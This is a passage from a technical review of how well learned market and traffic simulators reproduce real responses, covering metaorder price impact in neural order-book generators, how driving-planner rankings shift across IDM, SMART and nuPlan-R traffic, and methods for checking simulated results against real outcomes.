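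| Share | Exponent | Amplitude | Ordinary run ÷ blind run | Impact remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 0.66–0.93 | 2.2–8.6 | 5–26 | 88–136% |
| Nvidia | 0.97–1.15 | 7.4–19 | 8–23 | 89–167% |
| Alphabet | 0.73–1.21 | 1.7–13 | 3–26 | 18–167% |
| EA | 0.84–1.12 | 12–50 | 13–38 | 118–137% |
| Microsoft | 0.63–0.86 | 3.1–8.8 | 9–18 | 72–121% |
| Recorded markets | about 0.5 | about 0.5–1 | – | about 50–67% |

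None of the 95% intervals for the exponents included 0.5. On AMD, the metaorder moved the simulated price by 17 to 70 basis points, 4 to 17 times as far as the square-root law predicts with an amplitude of 0.5.

No generator showed credible relaxation on any share. In most cases, the price kept moving in the metaorder's direction after the last child order. The three lowest figures, 18% and 24% on Alphabet and 72% on Microsoft, came from generators with heavy drift, so Nigmatulin and colleagues don't count them as relaxation.

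They suggest that the simulated traders place too few new orders to replace those the metaorder consumes. They tentatively attribute this to limited memory, because the generators train on windows of 500 or 4,000 messages, which are too short to retain the price from before a 40,000-message metaorder. The two generators with 4,000-message windows did no better overall, but even those windows cover only a tenth of the metaorder.

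Another possible cause, which the benchmark doesn't test, is the confusion between conditioning and intervening described earlier for traffic. In recorded data, a run of purchases often comes from a large investor partway through a metaorder, so more purchases follow. A generator given 100 injected purchases may therefore add the purchases that such an investor would make next. The price would then rise too steeply and keep rising after the real agent stops buying.

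The amplitudes were highest on EA, the one share missing from the training data, although the generators matched its recorded statistics about as well as those of the other shares. Part of the difference may arise because the benchmark measures amplitude relative to each share's own volatility. A generator that moves every share by a similar percentage will have a higher amplitude on a calmer share.

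The metaorders were small, which complicates the comparison with 0.5. On AMD, a full metaorder was only about 2,000 shares. If AMD's daily volatility was around 3%, the published price changes and amplitudes imply that this was about 0.07% of daily volume. *Co-impact* finds that impact is nearly proportional to size in this range, so some of the high exponents may be realistic. However, *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) estimated an exponent of 0.48 from about 190,000 futures metaorders averaging roughly 0.1% of daily volume.

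However, order size can't explain the high amplitudes. If impact is proportional to size for small orders and to the square root of size for larger ones, small orders move the price less than the square-root law predicts, which would lower the amplitudes.

The results come from one month, January 2026, on one exchange. Nigmatulin and colleagues estimate that a moderately unusual month could shift an exponent beyond its confidence interval. They tested only one participation rate, one child order size for each stock, and orders that trade immediately. Many execution strategies place orders that wait in the book. All five generators use related kinds of neural network and the same training data, so the results may not apply to other designs.

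### Resemblance does not predict the response

The benchmark also measures how closely each generator's free-running output matches recorded data, using the distances from LOB-Bench. One of these is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the recorded and simulated cumulative curves. On Microsoft, the generators that looked most like the real market had the least realistic responses:

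| Generator | Distance from recorded data | Exponent | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba3-4k | 0.134 | 0.86 | 8.8 |
| Mamba3 | 0.163 | 0.81 | 7.6 |
| GDN | 0.178 | 0.79 | 8.3 |
| S5-120M | 0.214 | 0.63 | 3.1 |
| S5-4k | 0.226 | 0.69 | 3.5 |

For these five generators, the rank correlation between resemblance and closeness to an exponent of 0.5 was −0.90, though with so few this could be chance. When Nigmatulin and colleagues included the other simulators, the correlation was −0.71 for Microsoft but +0.54 for Alphabet. A developer therefore can't use resemblance to predict which simulator will have the better response. The ranking by response was much more stable, with the generators in nearly the same order on every share.

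### Why earlier tests looked better

Two earlier studies reported responses close to the square-root law. *MarS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a simulator built on a large neural network that generates orders. Trading agents bought different amounts over five minutes, and the study concluded from 624,000 simulated price paths that the impact followed the law. *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (Bodor and Carlier, 2025) simulated the market for German government bond futures and measured an exponent of 0.55.

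| | Li and colleagues | Bodor and Carlier | Nigmatulin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaorder | 10 parts over 5 minutes | 10 child orders over 5 minutes | 100 child orders over 12,000–73,000 messages |
| Direction | Buying only | Buying only | Buying and selling |
| How a metaorder grows | Larger parts | Larger child orders | More child orders |
| Blind run | None described | None described | Yes |
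| Exponent | Consistent with 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.63–1.21 |
| After trading stops | Similar to real markets, according to the researchers | Falls by 20% | No credible fall |

The metaorders in the bond study were much larger. The biggest was twice the average five-minute volume, or nearly 2% of a day's trading, which is well inside the range where the square-root law holds. Even a metaorder half that size had child orders of about 400 contracts, while the best ask held about 250 on average. Child orders would therefore often have used up the best price level, and without a blind run it is impossible to tell how much of the impact came from that.

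The simulators may also have been better. Bodor and Carlier's model receives the imbalance between buying and selling over the last 20 seconds, one minute, five minutes and 15 minutes. When they removed these inputs, the price rose in a straight line during the metaorder and then stayed up, the same two faults that Nigmatulin and colleagues found. This supports the idea that the five generators lack memory. But the imbalance can't exceed 100%, so its effect must level off as the agent keeps buying, which may curve the price response for reasons unrelated to how real traders behave.

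MarS's order model had up to about a billion parameters, compared with 55 to 120 million in the generators that Nigmatulin and colleagues tested. MarS also had a second network that plans order flow a minute at a time. Its agents traded differently too, waiting at the best bid for most of each 30-second interval before buying whatever they still needed. The two studies therefore don't contradict the newer results, but they can't be compared directly with them because nobody has run these simulators through the same test.

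### What an execution agent would learn

In *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025) trained an execution agent in a simulated market. An agent trained this way learns the simulator's market impact.

A simple calculation shows how a wrong amplitude affects the amount an agent buys. Suppose an agent expects a share to rise by $\alpha$ for reasons unrelated to its own trading. If the price follows the square-root law throughout the purchase, the agent's average cost is two thirds of the final impact. When it buys a fraction $q$ of daily volume, its expected profit is proportional to

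$$q\left(\alpha - \tfrac{2}{3}\,\sigma Y\sqrt{q}\right)$$

This is largest when $\sqrt{q} = \alpha/(\sigma Y)$, so doubling the amplitude cuts the best size to a quarter. The table assumes a daily volatility of 2%, an expected rise of 10 basis points and a true amplitude of 0.5. Nigmatulin and colleagues measured the other two amplitudes on AMD, one for S5-4k and one for a simpler queue-reactive model, in which the rate of new orders depends on how many are already waiting.

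| Amplitude in the simulator | Size the agent learns to buy | True average cost | True profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 1% of daily volume | 6.7 bp | 3.3 bp |
| 4.0 (S5-4k) | 0.016% | 0.8 bp | 9.2 bp |
| 0.09 (queue-reactive) | 31% | 37 bp | −27 bp |

With the high amplitude, the agent buys so little that it earns about 4% of the available profit. With the low amplitude, it loses about 250 times as much as the best strategy would earn, if the square-root law still holds for such a large order. Espana and colleagues also used a queue-reactive market, but they may have calibrated it differently, so this loss isn't an estimate for their agent.

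Underestimating the exponent is also more dangerous than overestimating it. Hey and colleagues calculated what happens when a trader uses the wrong exponent in an otherwise correct model. A trader who assumes that impact is proportional to size trades too cautiously and makes less profit, but rarely loses money. If the assumed exponent is too low, the trader buys too much and can lose heavily. Most of the neural generators' errors in size and steepness are therefore on the safer side.

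The missing relaxation is more dangerous. Suppose an agent buys in two equal halves with a pause in between, and each half pushes the price up by 10 basis points in a straight line. Alternatively, it buys only the first half, waits, and sells it again, pushing the price down by 10. The results depend on how much of the first impact remains after the pause:

| Impact remaining after the pause | Average cost of buying both halves | Profit from buying and selling one half |
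|---|---|---|
| 67% (recorded markets) | 8.3 bp | −3.3 bp |
| 100% (no relaxation) | 10 bp | 0 bp |
| 119% (S5-120M on AMD) | 11 bp | +1.9 bp |

In a real market, pausing halfway through a large order makes the second half cheaper. If the price impact of the first half doesn't fade, the pause makes no difference. In the simulated AMD market, the pause makes the second half more expensive, so the agent learns to rush. It also learns to buy shares, wait for its own purchase to push the price higher, and sell them at a profit. In a real market, it would lose money on every such round trip, even before paying the spread.

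Li and colleagues trained an execution agent inside MarS, and its prices improved from 6 basis points worse than their best fixed strategy to between 2 and 6 basis points better. But they also measured the improvement in MarS, so it shows that the agent adapted to the simulator, not that it would get better prices on an exchange.

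## How far the choice of simulator changes the test result

Testing the execution agent in a second simulator would help show how much of its improvement in MarS depended on that simulator. The test would keep the agent fixed, change only the background agents, and compare the results.

Everything except the simulator has to stay the same, including the starting scenes, the length of each rollout and the scoring rules. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) tests driving planners this way, in ordinary traffic and in traffic with up to two adversarial drivers at a time. If a planner fails to complete a scene, that scene stays in the average with a score of zero. Dropping failed scenes would make a planner look better in the traffic where it failed most often.

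Changing the simulated traffic can alter an agent's score, which matters if the agent must reach a fixed pass mark, or how releases rank, which matters when choosing between them. It can also alter how the agent fails, which engineers need to know to decide what to fix.

Li and colleagues tested four planners in AETHER and found that they ranked in the same order in replayed and reactive traffic, although neighbouring planners were too close to separate. The failures changed more. Across 656 paired episodes, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 in replayed traffic to 9 in reactive traffic. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, but that increase could be due to chance.

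They also replaced their reactive traffic with a few cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). About half of the episodes then changed from a collision to no collision or the reverse, compared with 5 to 6% when they repeated the same test. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of driving behaviour, because the IDM version also had fewer cars.

### Thirteen planners in IDM and SMART traffic

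Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, ran 13 planners in nuPlan, first among IDM cars and then among cars driven by the learned model SMART. They used 1,090 standard scenes and 280 hard ones, each 15 seconds long. nuPlan scores each scene out of 100 for progress, time to collision and comfort, but the score is zero if the planner causes a collision or leaves the road.

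| Planner type | Number of planners | Change on standard scenes, IDM to SMART | Change on hard scenes, IDM to SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 2 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Hybrid (learned parts plus written rules) | 4 | −3.3 | −4.8 |
| Trained to imitate recorded driving | 6 | −5.2 | −2.8 |
| Trained by trial and error (CaRL) | 1 | −3 | −3 |

Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that imitation planners deteriorate on simple scenes and rule-based planners on hard ones. The evidence on rule-based planners is weak because it comes from only two planners, which show opposite patterns. PDM-Closed, the stronger of the two, lost 4 points on the standard scenes and 2 on the hard ones. The other, which drives by the IDM rule itself, lost nothing on the standard scenes and 7 points on the hard ones.

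A planner's total score can stay the same even when the way it fails changes. The IDM planner scored 77 on the standard scenes in both kinds of traffic, but with SMART cars its collision score improved by 3.9 points and its progress score fell by 3.4. All six imitation planners had worse collision scores in SMART traffic, by 0.6 to 4.4 points.

In lane-change scenes, ten of the 13 planners scored higher with SMART cars than with IDM cars, though usually by less than five points, and eight scored higher when starting a right turn. SMART cars can react to a vehicle in the next lane, which IDM cars ignore. But only four planners scored higher when starting a left turn, and all 13 lost points in scenes where they had to stop behind another car.

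The points planners lose when following other cars could mean that IDM traffic is too easy to follow, or that SMART cars sometimes brake implausibly hard, as they did in ReactSim-Bench. In the second case, planners would be losing points because of the simulator's error. Hagedorn and colleagues trained their own version of SMART on nuPlan data, so it may not have this fault to the same degree.

For the same reason, the lower scores don't establish the paper's conclusion that testing with IDM traffic overestimates planners' performance. That conclusion depends on SMART responding more like real drivers than IDM does. The paper supports this mainly with measures of how closely the simulated traffic resembles recorded driving. SMART's cars were on average 0.75 metres from their recorded positions, compared with 9.60 metres for IDM, and SMART had a higher realism score on Waymo's challenge.

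### How much the rankings change

Hagedorn and colleagues also say that IDM traffic distorts planner rankings. Their published scores make it possible to check this with Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between planner $i$'s positions in two rankings of $n$ planners, then, when there are no ties,

$$\rho \;=\; 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1. If two rankings of five planners differ only in the order of the top two, the result is 0.9.

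The table gives correlations calculated from the published scores, with the usual adjustment for ties. The last three rows come from 30 lane-change scenes to which the interPlan benchmark adds cars.

| Scenes | Number of scenes | Average change in score, IDM to SMART | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,090 | −3.9 | 0.99 |
| Hard | 280 | −3.7 | 0.98 |
| Lane changes, light traffic | 10 | +0.2 | 0.85 |
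| Lane changes, medium traffic | 10 | −6.6 | 0.56 |
| Lane changes, dense traffic | 10 | −22.9 | 0.44 |

The ranking of planners barely changes between IDM and SMART traffic on the standard and hard sets, so a developer choosing between planners would usually make the same choice in either. A developer applying a fixed pass mark might get different results. With a pass mark of 80 on the standard set, six planners would pass among IDM cars and four among SMART cars.

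A correlation of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that two similar releases keep their order when the simulator changes. These 13 planners score from 51 to 93 among IDM cars, and most are far enough apart that a change of a few points can't reorder them. Two versions of one planner might differ by a single point, so the same change could reverse their order.

### Dense lane changes

In dense traffic, the choice of simulator has a much larger effect.

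| Planner | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PlanTF (imitation) | 74 | 42 |
| DTPP (hybrid) | 73 | 24 |
| CaRL (trial and error) | 66 | 29 |
| IDM planner (rules) | 63 | 53 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 62 | 46 |
| PlanCNN (imitation) | 61 | 0 |
| GameFormer (hybrid) | 28 | 37 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 16 | 27 |

When SMART cars replace IDM cars in the simulator, DTPP falls from second of the 13 planners to ninth. CaRL, which learned to drive among IDM cars, goes from leading PDM-Closed to trailing it by 17 points. The two rule-based planners rise from fourth and fifth to first and a tie for second.

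But those two planners did not win by changing lanes well. In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) test their own planner in replayed, IDM and SMART traffic. They point out that PDM-Closed can't change lanes at all. It scores about 62 among IDM cars at every density, which is roughly the score for staying in lane and driving safely on this benchmark. Hagedorn and colleagues say a lane change is often impossible in dense SMART traffic, so a planner that never tries one has an advantage there.

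Each density has only ten scenes, so DTPP's loss of 49 points equals about five scenes going from a perfect score to zero. A different ten scenes could change the planners' ranking. PlanTF's scores among IDM cars (50 in light traffic, 41 in medium and 74 in dense) also suggest that individual scenes strongly affect the scores. The results show that planners' scores for lane changes in dense traffic can depend heavily on the simulator, but the correlation of 0.44 is only a rough estimate.

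Hagedorn and colleagues made the simulation repeatable by always choosing SMART's most probable next movement, so the SMART cars also had only one response to each sequence of events. If the model gives a 60% chance that a driver yields to a merging car and a 40% chance that the driver holds speed, the simulated driver yields every time. A planner that crashes whenever the driver holds speed would then pass every time. The realism score the paper cites for SMART comes from varied rollouts, so it doesn't describe this single-response version.

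### The logged human drive as a check on the simulator

A recorded human drive is a useful extra test subject because a person completed it. Hagedorn and colleagues put the test car on its recorded path in each kind of traffic. On the standard scenes, it scored 94 among replayed cars, 80 among IDM cars and 76 among SMART cars. They took the replay score from earlier work, so it may cover a slightly different set of scenes.

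The human's driving was identical each time, so the drop of 14 to 18 points comes from the traffic. Some of the drop may reflect unrealistic reactions in that traffic. But even perfectly realistic traffic could diverge from the log, and a recorded drive can't adapt as a real driver would, so it may collide with whatever is in its way. A score of 76 is therefore not an upper limit for planners, and PDM-Closed scores 89 in the same SMART traffic.

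*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for lower scores in reactive traffic. Some rules penalise a planner for leaving the recorded path, and reactive traffic makes that path harder to follow. In a test of 150 scenes, the paper's planner scored 10.1 percentage points below the human recording for compliance with two rules tied to the recorded drive, but only 0.04 points below it on 16 safety and traffic rules that were not. This could explain part of the planners' losses but not the human drive's, because the recording follows its own path perfectly in any traffic.

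### Two learned simulators, opposite verdicts

nuPlan-R also replaces IDM cars with learned ones, and Peng and colleagues tested eight planners and the human drive in it. On a random set of scenes, the planners' order was exactly the same as among IDM cars. On the hard set, the rank correlation was 0.71.

Both teams used the same hard set and several of the same planners, so their results can be compared. The IDM column gives Hagedorn and colleagues' scores. Peng and colleagues' IDM scores for these planners are within about 1.4 points of those.

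| Driver, hard scenes | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | nuPlan-R traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged human drive | 69 | 64 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 | 72 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 63 | 76 |
| PlanTF | 59 | 58 | 73 |
| IDM planner | 62 | 55 | 57 |
| GC-PGP | 43 | 41 | 46 |

PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, beats Diffusion Planner, an imitation planner, by 11 points in SMART traffic but loses to it by about 8 in nuPlan-R traffic. The papers reporting these results both present their traffic as more realistic than IDM traffic, yet they favor different planners.

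The most likely reason is that nuPlan-R replays the log for every vehicle except those that interact most with the planner, and replay favours planners that drive like the recorded human. Replacing IDM cars with nuPlan-R changes the scores in a very similar way to replacing them with full replay. On the standard scenes, full replay raises the human drive's score from 80 to 94, Diffusion Planner's from 83 to 90 and PlanTF's from 77 to 85, and leaves PDM-Closed's at 93. On the random scenes, nuPlan-R raises the same three scores from 76 to 94, 83 to 88 and 79 to 85, and lowers PDM-Closed's by a point.

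nuPlan-R keeps cars that the planner doesn't affect on their recorded paths, which may still be better than letting a model move them. But the human drive's high score isn't independent evidence of realistic reactions, since it also scores 94 when every other car replays its recorded path.

The choice of measure also changes the planners' ranking. Diffusion Planner had a higher average score than PlanTF, but Peng and colleagues also counted the hard scenes in which a planner scored more than half the maximum on every core measure. PlanTF did so in 67% of scenes, Diffusion Planner in 65% and PDM-Closed in 47%.

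### Eight kinds of traffic

BehaviorBench, a benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, compares five planners in eight kinds of traffic: IDM, SMART, replay, a plain self-play driver, and a second self-play driver set to cautious, normal, aggressive or a mixture of the three. A planner scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, its score depends on comfort and how well it follows its lane.

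The table covers 1,000 scenes that the researchers chose for their difficult interactions. The hybrid uses PDM-Closed by default and the self-play planner when PDM-Closed finds no acceptable move. The last column gives the traffic's score on the 2024 version of Waymo's realism measure.

| Traffic | PDM-Closed | Self-play planner | Hybrid | Realism of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 24.1 | 45.1 | 57.1 | 0.67 |
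| Plain self-play | 29.2 | 59.5 | 74.0 | 0.64 |
| SMART | 30.4 | 47.2 | 62.9 | 0.74 |
| Log replay | 20.7 | 37.1 | 52.4 | 0.80 |
| Aggressive | 20.8 | 46.5 | 53.2 | 0.68 |
| Normal | 14.0 | 42.6 | 47.0 | 0.69 |
| Cautious | 8.4 | 40.1 | 39.1 | 0.68 |
| Mixture | 12.7 | 42.6 | 44.9 | 0.68 |

These three planners rank in the same order in seven of the eight kinds of traffic. In cautious traffic, the self-play planner and the hybrid score too closely to rank, given how much their scores vary between training runs. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, the hybrid comes first in all eight kinds of traffic. PDM-Closed comes second when the other cars are IDM, plain self-play, SMART or replayed cars, and the self-play planner comes second in the other four kinds.

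Cautious traffic is the hardest setting for two of the three planners, while the third, the self-play planner, does slightly worse under replay. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that cautious drivers get in the way of a planner that won't negotiate, so it doesn't reach its goal. Testing only against aggressive drivers would therefore miss a large part of PDM-Closed's weakness. The realism score can't be used to predict this difference, because cautious and aggressive traffic both score 0.68, yet PDM-Closed's result is more than twice as high in one as in the other.

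The self-play planner does best in plain self-play traffic, where the other drivers were trained the same way. Part of the reason is that this traffic is easier. Compared with IDM traffic, it raises the scores of PDM-Closed, the IDM planner and SMART used as a planner by 5 to 6 points each, but it raises the self-play planner's score by 14. The remaining 9 points or so seem to come from having trained with similar drivers.

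More training didn't remove that advantage. At checkpoints up to 100 billion simulated driver steps, the self-play planner almost never caused a collision when driving among drivers like itself, but its collision rate among IDM cars stayed about ten times as high. Developers who test a planner only in the traffic it trained with can easily miss a fault this large.

### Judging simulators by how they rank planners

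A good simulator would reproduce the true ranking of a group of planners, if that ranking were known. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) built a test on this idea in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, a Waymo study, using 64 planners created from a single design. At each step, a planner considers between 9 and 81 paths, each with a constant steering angle and acceleration, and looks 6, 8, 12 or 16 steps ahead. It takes the first step of the best path and then repeats the process.

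The researchers ran all 64 planners in four learned simulators: a small and a large model, each before and after extra training by trial and error. They then compared each simulator's ranking of the planners with the "true" ranking.

| Simulator | Rank correlation with log replay | Rank correlation with the other three simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.859 | 0.911–0.954 |
| Small model, extra training | 0.865 | 0.925–0.959 |
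| Large model | 0.845 | 0.932–0.959 |
| Large model, extra training | 0.866 | 0.911–0.932 |

Peng, Luo and colleagues took the "true" ranking of the planners from log replay. They acknowledge that no simulator fully reproduces real behaviour and that they couldn't know how the planners would have performed on real roads. They chose replay as the most neutral option. Replay would score a perfect 1 by this standard, even though they also call it a poor choice because it doesn't react.

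They conclude that the extra training makes a simulator better at judging planners. The improvements of 0.006 and 0.021 are small, and the training rewarded simulated drivers for staying close to their recorded positions, so it should bring results closer to replay whether or not the drivers' reactions improved. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, treated lower agreement with replay as a good sign. Neither interpretation can be checked without real outcomes.

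The four learned simulators' estimates of the planners' average rewards differ by 0.4 to 1.0 from one another, but by about 10 from replay. The learned simulators' estimates are probably similar partly because all four can react, but their shared network design and training data may also contribute.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose three simulators each rank the worse of two planners first 20% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three rank the same planner first, the chance that they are wrong is only about 1.5%. But if half of each simulator's errors come from a fault that all three share, that chance rises to about 14%, not much better than the 20% for a single simulator.

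All five neural order generators in the LOB-Impact Benchmark fail to reproduce the fall in price after a metaorder. They would therefore all undervalue an execution strategy that pauses halfway through, and their agreement would be little evidence that the estimate is correct.

A test result that holds in several plausible simulators is stronger evidence than a result from one, provided the simulators could be wrong in different ways. IDM cars, a model learned from logs and a self-play population make a better set than three versions of SMART. A developer should first exclude any simulator that fails basic tests of how its agents respond, and should include at least one that was not used to train the agent being tested.

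Listing each simulator's results separately is more useful than averaging them, because an average depends on which simulators the developer included. On nuPlan's hard scenes, for example, CaRL beats PDM-Closed by 9 points among IDM cars and 8 among SMART cars, so the choice between those planners doesn't depend on which simulator is right. The choice between PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner does depend on the simulator, and running more rollouts in either one won't resolve it. That requires finding the scenes where the simulators rank the two planners differently and getting evidence of how real drivers behave in them.

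## Checking simulated results against real outcomes

When two simulators rank PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner in opposite orders, running both planners on real roads would show which ranking is right. Real-world testing is the most directly relevant test for a release decision, but it is possible only with agents that someone is already willing to run among real people or with real money.

### Measuring agreement

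Let $R_i$ be agent $i$'s real result, such as its failure rate, and $S_i$ its simulated result, for $N$ agents. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

$$r \;=\; \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

Here $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ are the averages. Spearman's rank correlation, used in the previous section to compare simulators, is the same formula applied to the agents' positions in each ranking.

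The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) also takes into account how much a ranking mistake matters. For each agent, it looks at the other agents that the simulator put on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real difference among them, and averages these differences over all agents:

$$\text{MMRV} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\,\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the simulator reverses the order of } i \text{ and } j\big]$$

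The bracket equals 1 if the order is reversed and 0 otherwise. In this invented example, three simulators estimate the failure rates of three agents.

| | Reality | Simulator X | Simulator Y | Simulator Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2% | 0.2% | 3% | 2% |
| Agent B | 4% | 0.4% | 2% | 10% |
| Agent C | 10% | 1.0% | 10% | 4% |
| Pearson correlation | – | 1.00 | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| Rank correlation | – | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
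| MMRV (percentage points) | – | 0 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Average error (percentage points) | – | 4.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Simulators Y and Z each rank one pair of agents in the wrong order, so they have the same rank correlation. But the real failure rates of the misranked agents differ by 2 points for Y and 6 points for Z, and only the MMRV reflects this difference.

Simulator X scores perfectly on all three measures of agreement, even though each failure rate it gives is a tenth of the real one. If the developer's limit were a 1% failure rate, all three agents would pass in simulator X but fail in reality.

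Correlations also depend on which agents the developer includes. Adding one very bad agent usually raises the Pearson correlation, because almost any simulator will score it poorly. With few agents, a high correlation can also arise by chance. A simulator that ranked five agents at random would reach a rank correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared simulated and real results for five programs that control robot arms. One simulator, VLA-Arena, gave the same ranking as the real trials when the researchers varied the wording of the instructions. When they varied lighting and image quality instead, its rank correlation with the real results was zero. The real ranking is also uncertain. Each real success rate came from about 45 trials, so its standard error could be as large as 7 percentage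 points, which is enough to reverse the order of programs of similar quality.

### Road tests and their simulated twins

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 peer-reviewed studies of how simulated driving tests differ from real ones. Of these, 132 directly compared simulation with reality or matched the two in some way. The review found that 107 studies reported measures of what a camera or laser sensor records, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported how often a driving system passed a test or had to hand back control.

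The last group is the most relevant to a release decision, because a simulator can reproduce camera images well and still produce the wrong test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of wrong result. False confidence occurs when the simulator is easier than reality and misses real failures. False alarms are simulated failures that don't happen on the road, and they lead engineers to look for faults that don't exist. The review excludes industrial reports, so developers may have better comparisons than the published ones.

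A common design is to drive a real route, rebuild it in a simulator, and have the same software drive the rebuilt version. *Cam2Sim* (2026) did this for an urban drive, using a driving model that works from camera images. The model's simulated driving was closer to its real driving when the simulator built images from the real recording than when it used ordinary computer graphics. This is useful evidence about simulating camera images, but a single urban scenario provides little evidence about how other drivers react.

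The self-driving truck company Waabi has published the best-known figure from paired tests. In *Simulator realism* (2025), Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's founder, reports a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator, Waabi World. This is unrelated to Waymo's realism score. Waabi reconstructs a real drive as a digital twin, including the weather, the road and the other vehicles. It starts the simulator from this twin, lets the same software release drive for typically tens of seconds, and compares the truck's simulated path with its real one:

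$$\text{score} \;=\; \left(1-\text{average relative distance}\right)\times 100$$

Urtasun argues that comparing simulated and real outcomes in pairs is better than comparing overall statistics. A truck might brake hard equally often in simulation and in reality, but for different reasons. In simulation, it might wrongly detect pedestrians in crowded places, while in reality it might mistake pieces of tyre on a motorway for something dangerous. The overall counts would match, but a paired comparison would reveal the difference.

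The 99.7% is hard to interpret, though, because Urtasun doesn't give the number of pairs or explain what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance travelled, a simulated truck that covers 500 metres in 20 seconds would be 1.5 metres from its real position on average. That error is small enough for many purposes but could matter when judging whether a merge is safe. The average also hides rare failures. If 997 of 1,000 simulated paths matched perfectly and the other three had a relative distance of 1, the score would again be 99.7%.

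A bigger limitation is that the real drive in each pair shows only how people reacted to the release that was driving the truck. A new release that merges into shorter gaps needs its own real drives before anyone can calculate its score.

According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), other companies don't share similar measurements. Waymo told Axios that internal benchmarks show its simulator has the highest realism to date, but gave no number. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, objected to using simulated data both to build simulators and to validate them.

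NVIDIA reports that its simulator AlpaSim reduced the variance of some real-world driving measurements by up to 83%. This figure measures how much simulated runs improved an estimate based on real drives, not how realistic the simulator is. It depends on a statistical method explained below.

In *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety*, Waabi also describes a test in which a real truck drives itself along a test track while onboard software adds simulated road users to its sensor readings. This can expose errors in how the simulator models the truck's brakes, steering and computing delays, but it can't show whether the simulated road users behave like people.

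### Fleet records and simulated forecasts

Developers can also test a simulator against a fleet's driving record if they write down the simulator's forecast before the fleet drives. Suppose a simulator forecasts 20 minor crashes over the next ten million miles, and the fleet then has 31. If 20 were the correct average, 31 or more crashes would happen only about 1% of the time, so the forecast was probably too low.

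Waymo told Axios that its cars had about a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or worse as human drivers would have had over the same 127 million miles, which the cars drove without a human driver. This comparison is evidence about the cars' safety, but it doesn't show whether Waymo's simulator predicted their crash rate, because it doesn't include a simulated forecast.

Even a record of this size provides little information about the rarest outcomes. Urtasun puts the rate for human drivers at roughly one fatality per 100 million miles. A fleet with that rate would average about 1.3 fatalities in 127 million miles, but would have a 28% chance of none.

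A fleet record usually covers several software releases. If the developer fixed a fault partway through, the overall crash rate combines the rates from before and after the fix, so a simulator of the current release shouldn't match it.

### Agreement with another simulator

Some reported correlations compare simulated results with other simulated results. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that needs less computation because it avoids running a full interactive simulation. The planner first chooses a four-second path from a real camera recording. It then receives pre-made images from positions near the end of that path, and the test scores what it would do next from each one. Positions closest to where the planner would have ended up get the most weight.

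Across 83 planners, the two-stage test's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with 0.83 for a simpler test without the second stage. But nuPlan is also a simulator, so this correlation doesn't measure agreement with real driving outcomes. A test that agreed perfectly with nuPlan would reproduce any mistakes in how nuPlan ranks planners.

Some of the agreement may also come from shared assumptions, since Cao and colleagues use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) for the surrounding traffic, as nuPlan usually does for its reactive traffic. Their planners also range from learned models to baselines that keep moving the same way, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

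### Forecast and realised trading costs

A trading firm can compare the cost of each live order with its simulator's forecast, but firms rarely publish these comparisons. The market simulator tests described earlier mostly use average price changes after other investors' metaorders, rather than the tested agent's own live costs.

The main difficulty is noise. In the earlier example, a fund buys 1% of a day's volume at an expected average cost of 6.7 basis points, and the share's daily volatility is 2%. If the fund buys steadily all day, ordinary price movements change its average price by about $2\%/\sqrt{3}$, or 115 basis points, in a typical day. To measure the average cost to within 2 basis points with 95% confidence, the fund would need nearly 13,000 such metaorders. If movements of the whole market explained half of the variance, subtracting them would cut the number to about 6,400.

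Correlation across individual orders is a poor test of a market simulator because the noise in realised costs is much larger than the variation in expected costs. Even if a simulator forecast every metaorder's expected cost perfectly, and those forecasts had a standard deviation of 5 basis points, their correlation with realised costs would be only about 0.04.

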